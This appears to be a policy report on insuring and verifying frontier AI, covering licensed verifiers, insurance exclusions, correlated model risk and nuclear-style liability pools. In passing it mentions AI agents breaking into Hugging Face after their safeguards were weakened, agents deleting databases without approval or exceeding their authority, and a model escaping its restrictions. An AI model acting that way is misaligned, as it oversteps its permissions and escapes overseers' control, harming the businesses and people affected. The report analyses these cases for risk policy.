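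The bill is weaker on enforcing a verifier's findings. A developer that failed to respond to a report or lied about its response could face fines of up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not itself require the developer to make the changes the IVO recommends, although regulations might. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act when a verifier has found a gap but no catastrophe is imminent. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would do this by letting officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

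Accounts of the bill's effect on state law are confusing because the sponsors changed the bill. Roll Call (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The July bill covers a narrower range of subjects but has no expiry date. Trahan's November outline would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

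The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in its July form. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill's referral to committee on 23 July as the latest action. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of the three speakers at a panel on 1 December doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year.

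### When developers choose their verifier

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks all these schemes share a flaw, which is that the developer usually chooses and pays its verifier. A strict verifier therefore risks losing clients to lenient ones, so Weil expects competition to make verifiers more lenient, although it is meant to improve them. Like Zeltser, he compares verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, and he adds that companies selling securities could shop around for the best rating.

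The federal bill could make the problem worse than it was in credit ratings, because so few companies are large enough to need an IVO. A verifier with three clients would lose about a third of its income if one left, so it would have to be very confident in a bad finding before reporting it.

Advocates often answer by pointing to UL, which manufacturers pay for its safety label. Weil replies that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want the label to be reliable, and manufacturers have to pay for serious tests. Customers of a frontier developer have less reason to care whether its model might attack some other company.

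The government can set rules for verifiers and withdraw their licences. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result of an assessment and requires verifiers to be free of their clients' control. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to check an earlier one.

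These rules guard better against corruption than against an IVO's desire to keep a client. Even if an IVO's fee does not depend on this year's result, the client may not hire it again after a bad one. The threat of losing its licence could outweigh the temptation to be lenient, but only if officials are likely to notice.

Weil doubts that they would notice. He argues that to police verifiers, the government needs experts who can challenge technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If it had such experts, it would have much less reason to hire private verifiers.

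This argument is only partly convincing, because checking an assessment usually takes fewer people than doing one. In the United States, listed companies choose and pay their own accounting firms, and a public oversight board inspects a sample of the firms' audits. The board still finds serious faults in many audits, but its inspections give auditors a reason to be careful. An AI agency could similarly have two verifiers assess the same model and investigate when they disagree. It would need some staff who understood the disagreement, but far fewer than it would need to test every model.

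Withdrawing a licence is a weaker threat when there are few verifiers. If only three were licensed and one lost its licence, the other two might not have enough staff to take over its clients, so officials might overlook mediocre work to keep the system running. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. These reports would at least reveal a shortage.

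The agency also needs evidence of poor work by verifiers before a disaster happens, and incident reports would supply some of it. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, within 72 hours. If a model escaped its restrictions soon after a verifier had praised them, officials would have good reason to examine the verifier's methods.

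The July bill would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. A careless IVO would owe the victims nothing, and its licence would be almost the only thing it could lose. Yet Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, welcomed the bill by calling for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The immunity may be necessary to attract any applicants, since a small testing firm could not pay for a catastrophe and might not enter a business where one mistake could ruin it. But it strengthens Weil's complaint that nobody in the scheme loses money when an assessment is wrong.

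A more direct remedy would be for the agency to assign each developer a verifier and pay for the work out of a levy on the industry. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. Assigned verifiers would have less reason to please developers, but also less reason to cut their own costs, which competition is meant to encourage. Utah legislators are considering how to handle the same conflict, according to Keith, but neither California's law nor the July bill takes the choice of verifier away from developers.

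### Making the verifier an insurer

Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, with the insurer acting as the verifier. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. The insurer would assess the developer, set a premium, and provide cover only if the developer fixed any problems the insurer found. The insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent firm to do the testing.

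The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but a lenient insurer would pay for the accidents it failed to prevent. Weil's scheme, unlike Ball's, would let victims sue the developer, which would also preserve the insurer's reason to prevent harm.

Policies would normally last a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a large new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. It would charge more where the risk was hard to judge, which Weil calls a tax on opacity, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to evaluate.

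Like earlier kinds of insurance, his plan works best for harms that happen fairly often. For a disaster that might happen once in fifty years, an insurer could undercharge for decades, win clients from more careful rivals and report a profit every year.

Weil accepts that the risk of extreme catastrophes would have little effect on premiums, because no insurer could pay for them. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. But officials would need to understand frontier AI to oversee those risks or show that an assessment was false, and they would need some idea of how dangerous each developer was to decide how much insurance it should carry. Weil's objection to licensed verifiers, that the government needs expertise it lacks, therefore applies in part to his own plan.

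Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses help prevent catastrophes. His example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It involved weakened safeguards and a failure to contain the agents, and Weil thinks the worst disasters would involve the same failures. An insurer that demanded better containment to avoid paying for break-ins would also make those disasters less likely.

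How far this helps depends on how many precautions prevent both ordinary claims and catastrophes. Suppose that each of two precautions costs $50 million a year. One reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion data breach by ten percentage points, and the other reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The first saves an expected $100 million a year, and the second saves society an expected $1 billion a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $20 billion would save only $20 million a year from the second, less than the precaution costs, so it would insist on the first and ignore the second. Better containment might prevent both kinds of loss, but withholding a model that could help terrorists make a weapon might prevent no ordinary claims.

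The two designs could be combined by having an insurer choose the developer's verifier from a list of licensed bodies and having the verifier report to both the insurer and the government. The verifier would then rely for repeat business on a company that loses money if the verifier is too lenient, while officials would see its findings on risks too large for the insurer to care about. Weil says that connecting verification to insurance would take only an amendment to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. The amendment would have to let insurers choose the verifier, since the July text requires the developer to hire it.

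## What AI insurance can be bought today

Weil's plan would work only if insurers sold frontier developers large liability policies, and at the end of 2026 they did not. Ordinary businesses that use AI could buy policies written for it from a few insurers, but most of their cover came from older policies that do not mention AI, and insurers had begun to withdraw that cover.

### Silent AI cover

If a shop's delivery robot knocks someone over, the shop's ordinary liability policy probably pays, because it covers injuries to the public and does not mention robots. Coverage of AI risks under a policy that does not mention them is called silent AI cover. The insurance broker Aon puts more than 90 percent of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report from October 2026.

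It is uncertain how much these older policies would pay. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2025) compared seven common types of policy with 15 kinds of AI risk. Cyber insurance was rated highest, mainly for data breaches and technical failures. One of the largest gaps in coverage was harm caused by an AI system acting on its own, which PocketOS later faced. The ratings rest on expert judgment because there were too few claims to analyze. Lawyers also interpret the same policies differently. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that employment insurance may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool, while Kenneally finds that conventional policies typically exclude discrimination claims.

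Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report, explains that cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage. A company whose AI system hurts someone therefore needs its general liability policy, the type insurers have started to change.

Insurers have a good reason to change these policies, because they never assessed or charged for the AI risk in them, and AI can multiply an ordinary mistake. An article in the National Law Review points out that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers, while a bad email from an employee reaches one.

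### The new exclusions

Verisk, a data company, writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three of its optional exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. The table is based on Verisk's description, as reported by Carrier Management (2026).

| Form | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
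|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation. If a furniture shop's chatbot falsely called a rival a fraud, either of the first two forms could leave the shop to pay the damages itself. If the chatbot gave bad advice on fixing a bookcase to a wall and the bookcase fell on a customer, only CG 40 47 could apply. CG 35 08 could apply if a manufacturer used AI to design a bookcase that later collapsed.

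The forms define generative AI as a trained "machine-based learning system or model" that can create content or responses, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. That definition plainly covers chatbots, but lawyers could argue over whether it covers software that only ranks job applicants or steers a vehicle.

They could also argue over "arising out of", because AI does not have to be the main cause of the harm. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse to pay even if the builder's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. An exclusion worded this way gives builders no reason to check AI-assisted drawings, because it applies whether or not they do.

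Some insurers have written broader exclusions. Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. According to Carrier Management, it reportedly extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. A lawyer the publication interviewed said no leading court case had yet shown how judges would interpret any of these clauses.

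### Filing an exclusion and using it

An insurance marketplace called Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records for these exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July, Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Minnesota was the only state without a record. The count includes other kinds of business insurance besides general liability, and 2,369 of the records are already in force. The 2,369 figure is widely repeated, but Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* differs from the original count by presenting it as the number of exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

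Both numbers count filing records, not policies. Insurers file their wording state by state, so one decision by a national insurer can produce dozens of records. The count also leaves out non-admitted insurers, which do not have to file their wording with the states in the same way.

A filing gives an insurer permission to use a form. Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents, calls it a "back-pocket tool" in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, one that an insurer may use only for its riskiest customers. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that could use Verisk's exclusions, but AIG told the Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, told Carrier Management in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law describes their use so far as limited.

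The filings show that insurers are most worried about umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used up the customer's main policy. Big “I” cites an early 2026 analysis by the data firm Insuraviews, which found that about 40 percent of generative AI exclusions were for these policies. A company could therefore keep its cover for small AI accidents and lose it for large ones. Seven insurers had made more than 60 percent of the filings. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1 percent, so they are unlikely to stop the trend.

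Customers might slow the spread of AI exclusions. In October the head of insurance broking at Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. That threat protects large companies better than small builders, whose business is worth less to a rival insurer. Trades Coverage found no state-licensed insurer selling a separate policy that would restore the cover contractors lose to the exclusions. By contrast, businesses that lost silent cyber cover could buy cyber insurance.

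### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly includes losses caused by AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to the Hindustan Times. Armilla, AIUC and the British firm Testudo specialise in AI, and AIUC ties its cover to the AIUC-1 certificate. Kenneally also lists established insurers, including Hiscox and QBE, that have added some AI risks to their existing policies.

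AI insurance policies differ in what triggers a payment. Under a performance guarantee, which Munich Re and Armilla both sell, the insurer pays if a model does worse than its seller promised. For example, a seller might guarantee that its software will catch 95 percent of fraudulent payments, and the insurer would pay if it caught only 85 percent. Such claims are easy to settle because both sides can measure the result.

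Other policies list the events they cover. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to sell one to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. According to an article in the National Law Review, it will apply when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. It can pay for misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges, the correction of bad output, and claims by other people over discrimination, injury or property damage. It would probably cover the loss if an AI agent deleted its owner's databases without the required approval, even though no intruder was involved.

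Buyers still have to read the definitions. Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If a supplier replaced that model halfway through the year, the customer might lose its cover without having done anything. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, gives a particular answer, so this exclusion could remove much of the cover the customer thought it had bought. According to Wilkins in *Mind Your P's and C's*, the specialist insurer Mosaic avoids the problem by declining to cover such models.

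People in the industry disagree about whether AI needs its own policies. Digi24 quotes Jaymin Kim of Marsh, who sees AI as a new way of causing familiar kinds of harm and thinks separate policies would complicate matters. Vikram Desai of the consultancy Accenture compares the present with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers moved some risks from general policies to separate ones. Kim's approach would probably mean fewer disputes over which policy should pay. A separate policy is better for safety, because the insurer has to find out what the AI system does before setting a price.

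### Pricing without past claims

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from, so they often rely on simulated tests of how frequently a system makes mistakes. The Hindustan Times describes these tests as a de facto audit.

In a hypothetical example, a shop's AI agent handles 200,000 refund requests a year. The insurer tests it on 10,000 realistic requests, and it pays the wrong amount in 20 of them, an error rate of 0.2 percent. The insurer can expect about 400 wrong payments a year. If each costs $300, the expected loss is $120,000. The insurer adds its expenses and a margin for uncertainty to set the premium. If the shop halved the error rate, the expected loss would fall by $60,000, and the insurer could pass some of that on as a discount.

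The method is much weaker for rare failures. Suppose an agent gives no dangerous answers in 5,000 tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5 percent when p is about 0.06 percent. The insurer therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate that high, which would mean 120 dangerous answers in 200,000 conversations. If each cost $300, the total would be $36,000 and the uncertainty would hardly matter, but if each led to a $1 million injury claim, the insurer would have to price a yearly loss anywhere from nothing to $120 million.

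This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations and that nobody changes the agent afterwards. Even thorough testing of one client's agent will not show an insurer how many other clients' agents would fail on the same day.

### When many clients depend on one model

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each client has a 1 percent chance a year of a full claim. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. Its risk of paying much more than that in a single year depends on whether the claims are connected.

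| | Claims are independent | All clients depend on one model, which has a 1% yearly chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Typical year | $80 million to $120 million | Nothing |
| Very bad year | Over $130 million, less than once in 500 years | $10 billion, once in 100 years |

If claims are independent, the usual variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10 claims. A year with more than 130 claims would be very rare, because that is more than three standard deviations above the average. An insurer that charged $15,000 a policy would collect $150 million and make a profit almost every year.

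With one shared model, the same insurer would keep the whole $150 million in premiums in most years, but lose nearly $10 billion in the year the model failed. It would need about 67 years of premiums to pay that year's claims. Until then it would look unusually well run, with a 90 percent chance of getting through its first decade without a claim.

Real insurers fall between these extremes. If the clients were divided equally among four models that failed independently, the insurer would have about a 4 percent chance each year of losing at least $2.5 billion. A fault is also unlikely to cause every client to claim the full amount. But if all the clients used one model and a fault affected only a fifth of them, costing each $500,000, the insurer would still owe $1 billion, ten times what it expected to pay in a year. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that shared suppliers such as Amazon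 Web Services and Microsoft Azure have contributed to near misses of this kind in cyber insurance.

An insurer could limit the danger by refusing to take too many clients that use the same model, but it would need to know which models its clients use, and the Lloyd's survey found that insurers collect little data on this. Keeping each policy small is simpler, but 200 clients each claiming Munich Re's maximum of $50 million would still cost $10 billion.

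The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. The report proposes eight components, including shared incident data, catastrophe models, common standards and continuing monitoring of clients. The incident data and catastrophe models matter most for the problem in the table, because they would help insurers estimate how many claims one fault could cause. They are also hard to get from companies that compete with one another. The report warns that AI agents are becoming harder to insure, since their abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability.

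### What frontier developers can buy

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its plans to sell shares to the public. In the filing, as quoted in the National Law Review, Anthropic warns that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to insure the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also says it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

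This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to mention anything that could go wrong. CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites an expert on share offerings who said that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic did not estimate how large a catastrophe might be or how much insurers could pay.

The filing is more informative about losses that have already happened. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors for allegedly using pirated copies of their books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's insurance therefore fell short in an ordinary business lawsuit, without any catastrophe. CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*, a Romanian account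 of the filing, adds that Anthropic has promised some customers and outside testers to cover certain claims against them with no upper limit. Anthropic would have to pay anything above its insurance limits itself.

Brokers and insurers describe the same shortage. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* recounts an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the figure was in dispute. Aon's head of cyber risk said the industry did not yet have enough capacity to insure companies that supply AI models. He said it could not afford for one developer's mistake to turn into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", the situation shown in the table's last column.

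A year later George Lewin-Smith, the head of Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and gains if buyers think it is scarce, but his account fits the limits that insurers offer. Marsh's head of insurance broking also says there is too little capacity, but that this is changing.

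Developers can instead pay for losses themselves. According to the filing figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That would pay for many copyright settlements, but Anthropic has also committed to spending several times as much on computing over the next decade. OpenAI has considered setting money aside in a captive insurer, which it would own, so it would still bear the losses itself.

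Some developers buy specialist policies that cover far less than their possible losses. The Hindustan Times explains that these policies help to reassure investors and regulators, because they show that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. That reassurance should be modest, because an insurer that accepts $50 million of risk has shown it is willing to risk only that much. PYMNTS reports that AIUC estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion.

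### What insurers can enforce

An insurer can demand the most from a business that needs the policy to win customers. For example, it can require limits on what an AI agent may do. Cowbell's policy pays when an agent acts without a required approval, which could also encourage companies to decide which actions need approval. Insuraviews expects insurers to develop exclusions for AI use that don't apply if the customer discloses the use and an outsider can audit it. A builder would then have a reason to record who checked each drawing made with AI.

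These conditions would have to be new. Kenneally compared 11 precautions that cyber insurers commonly require with 15 threats to AI systems and judged that the precautions left about 78 percent of the threats' potential unaddressed on average. That figure is an expert's impression, but a second password, for example, clearly would not stop a chatbot from inventing a discount. Kenneally suggests requiring companies to check AI output before using it for important decisions, and to have people oversee those decisions.

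Insurers have probably not imposed such conditions on most of the AI risk they carry. If Aon is right, over 90 percent of that risk is silent, meaning it is covered by policies with no terms on how the customer should use AI. Asking customers about their AI use only partly solves this because, as Zurich's North American business told CNBC, companies do not always know where their employees use it.

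Insurers have very little influence over how frontier developers train their models. No one requires these companies to buy AI cover, and the policies on offer are too small to matter much to them. Munich Re offers at most $50 million of cover, which is less than 0.05 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. If an insurer offering that much cover asked Anthropic to delay a training run, Anthropic could do without the policy.

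Insurance for directors might give insurers more influence, because executives could lose their own money without it. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that this insurance could strengthen the voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. If staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, he argued, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors. But Baker and Griffith found that directors' insurers did little to monitor companies after selling them a policy. Sacks's idea could also backfire by giving executives a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems in writing.

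## Losses too large for private insurers

Larger policies would give insurers more influence over frontier developers, but only for losses that insurers could pay. Weil points out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. An insurer facing such a loss would be judgment-proof too, because it would pay up to its coverage limit or go bankrupt, and other people would bear the rest.

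Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and its insurer can pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $20 million. If the developer halved the risk, the expected harm would fall by $5 billion a year, but a premium based on the expected payout would fall by $10 million. That saving would matter little to a company that spends tens of billions on computing.

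Correlated losses are a greater threat to insurers than one large claim. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop, according to the Hindustan Times. Congress has already created backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and the two work very differently.

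### The Price-Anderson system

In the 1950s, American electricity companies did not want to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers were reluctant to sell. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers then combined their money in a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which still writes all the country's nuclear liability insurance.

The act makes reactor owners liable for all damages courts award to the public after an accident. If the release of radiation is severe, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove which company was careless.

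The table shows who would pay for an accident at one reactor. The amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and match those in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for the site of the accident | Private insurers, through ANI | The first $500 million |
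| Charges after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the system, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge, if needed | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | Not fixed |

For example, if an accident did $5 billion of damage, ANI would pay the first $500 million. Reactor operators would split the other $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors would owe $470 million even if all ten had run perfectly. The law limits these charges to $24.7 million per reactor each year. Operators would therefore need almost seven years to pay the maximum, and victims might have to wait for some of their money.

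No accident has yet caused enough damage to trigger these charges. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the insurers' staff quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, but the last lawsuits ended only in 2003. The system has therefore worked for a modest accident, but nobody knows how well it would handle a disaster.

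Victims would depend on Congress for compensation above the cap. *Senate Report 109-99* explains that Congress would "thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action was necessary, but the act does not specify where the money would come from.

### Why operators watch one another

The pooled charges give every operator a financial reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* similarly describes AI companies as hostages of one another, and recommends that they scrutinize each other as nuclear operators do. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member.

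The timing suggests that the charges were not the main reason operators took an interest in one another's safety. Congress had introduced them in 1975, when an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor, and Three Mile Island did not trigger them. But public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science, and operators had good reason to fear that another accident would end their business. The charges are now more than thirty times as large, so they probably do more to maintain that interest than they did to create it.

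The insurers also inspect plants. ANI employs nuclear engineers and charges more if they find problems. Trout cites evidence that ANI's ratings tend to agree with the government's reports and with the institute's safety index, which is usually private. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in safety.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics object that the cap spares nuclear companies part of the cost of a severe accident. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap would rise to $47.8 billion for a comparable American accident involving three reactors, but that would still leave almost half the damage uncovered.

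The value of this subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are. If an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion of that would be above the cap. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the cap is worth about $740,000 a year to the owner. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the cap is worth $7.4 million a year, far more than the $1.1 million that the owner of a site with one reactor typically pays for insurance.

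These figures assume that the owner could otherwise pay the whole $90 billion. A small electricity company would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so its victims may well get more from the pooled charges than from a lawsuit without a cap. The same cap would benefit a company such as Alphabet much more, because Alphabet could pay far more than $16 billion. An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act could keep the pooled charges but leave out the cap for companies that can afford to pay more.

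An AI liability pool would need a rule for which developers belong in it. Nuclear reactors below 100 megawatts do not pay the nuclear industry's pooled charges, and the federal government covers part of their liability instead. That may be reasonable for small reactors, but a small AI company could build a very dangerous model.

### The terrorism backstop

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary business policies without charging extra. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. According to Trout, O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

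Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to keep terrorism cover available to businesses. Insurers must offer it. After a large enough attack, each insurer pays losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the government can later recover some of its money by adding a charge to business insurance policies.

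Nuclear operators can make an accident less likely by running their reactors better. The taxpayers and businesses who pay under the terrorism act can do much less to prevent an attack, so the act mainly spreads the cost. AI developers are more like nuclear operators because they create much of the risk. Free government cover would give them less reason to reduce it. Weil suggests a public backstop of this kind for AI losses too large for insurers, with a cap that Congress could raise, but he wants developers to pay part of the cost.

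### Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against certain catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, and the insurer could not exclude those events.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of this cover, but that the market would probably fail somewhere above $500 million. He wants to use that failure to push developers into forming a mutual insurer, which would return any profits to its members. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a pool like ANI, which would charge more than a mutual.

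He would also bar developers from using captive insurers to meet the requirement. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft already own captives and could insure themselves, so no outsider would have a reason to question their judgment. Smaller rivals that could not do this might be unable to operate.

A $2 billion policy would have a limited effect on prices. In the earlier example, the $500 million precaution against a $100 billion accident would save an insurer with a $2 billion limit only $12 million a year. A mutual would therefore have to improve safety mainly through inspections, shared research and pressure from other members.

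Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, want a mutual insurer to enforce standards and have its members review one another's incidents and fund safety research together. They argue that courts are too slow and lack the expertise, and that most lawsuits settle without experts finding out what went wrong. All three work for AIUC, which could gain business if developers decided to set up an insurer.

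It is a good idea for AI developers to review each other's incidents, because engineers at a rival company would understand a failed safeguard better than most judges or insurers. But developers compete for the same customers and would worry about giving away secrets, whereas nuclear operators in the 1970s mostly sold electricity in separate regions and so lost little by showing each other their mistakes. Agreeing to delay a model could also cause developers trouble under competition law.

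Trout acknowledges that a single mutual insuring the whole industry could save money by keeping everyone's standards low, because courts applying negligence law often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its rivals.

Weil would have ordinary insurers cover the losses they can afford. For larger losses he suggests shared residual liability, under which every frontier developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused. An essay on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would make more money available to victims and give developers a reason to monitor and cooperate with one another. This might lead them to form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms did even though they compete fiercely and could have bought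 ordinary insurance.

If five developers had $20 billion each and one of them could take the $500 million precaution from the earlier example, shared liability would not give that developer enough reason to take it. It would still have only its own $20 billion to lose, so the precaution would save it just $120 million a year. But the other four would also save $120 million each. The total saving of $600 million is more than the precaution costs, so the developers would benefit from sharing the bill or forcing the careless one to act. None would pay for it alone. Shared liability therefore depends on developers being able to see what their rivals are doing and agree on a response.

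It also requires much more from each company than Price-Anderson does. If five developers split equally the $15 billion that nuclear operators might owe after an accident, each would pay $3 billion. A $100 billion catastrophe would use up all the assets of the five companies in the example, including the careful ones.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover smaller, recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophes. In the nuclear system, the industry's pooled money is instead for disasters.

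Stetler hopes to make developers safer by setting conditions for taking part. That could work if officials enforced the conditions and charged more for riskier developers. But the federal flood programme, another of his models, charged many homeowners too little for their risk, and Congress had to cancel $16 billion of the programme's debt in 2017.

| Plan | Who pays first | Who pays for larger losses | Who has a financial reason to prevent the largest losses |
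|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurer (Trout; Trout, Kvist and Dattani) | Developers together, through the mutual | The developer at fault, until it runs out of money | The developer and the mutual, each up to what it can pay |
| Compulsory insurance with shared liability (Weil) | The developer's insurer | All frontier developers, and possibly the government | Every frontier developer, up to its share |
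| Three tiers (Stetler) | Private insurers and an industry pool | The federal government | The government, and developers if it charges them according to risk |

Investors could also carry some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of the money if the disaster happens. Because the money is already set aside, it is available to victims even if the developer goes bankrupt, when charges on the developer might never be paid. But investors would need a clear definition of the disaster, and establishing that an AI model caused a power cut is harder than measuring the strength of an earthquake.

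### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers covered satellites before any insured satellite had failed, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Weil suggests that insurers assessing a frontier developer start with the computing power it uses for training, its safety test results, and how widely people use its models. Insurers would also have to ask experts about disasters that tests cannot reproduce.

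Experts are likely to disagree about the chance of a very large loss. Suppose half put the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim at 1 in 1,000 and half put it at 1 in 50. The insurer's expected yearly payout is $2 million under the first estimate and $40 million under the second, an average of $21 million. A cautious insurer would charge much more than $21 million, because underestimating the risk could ruin it.

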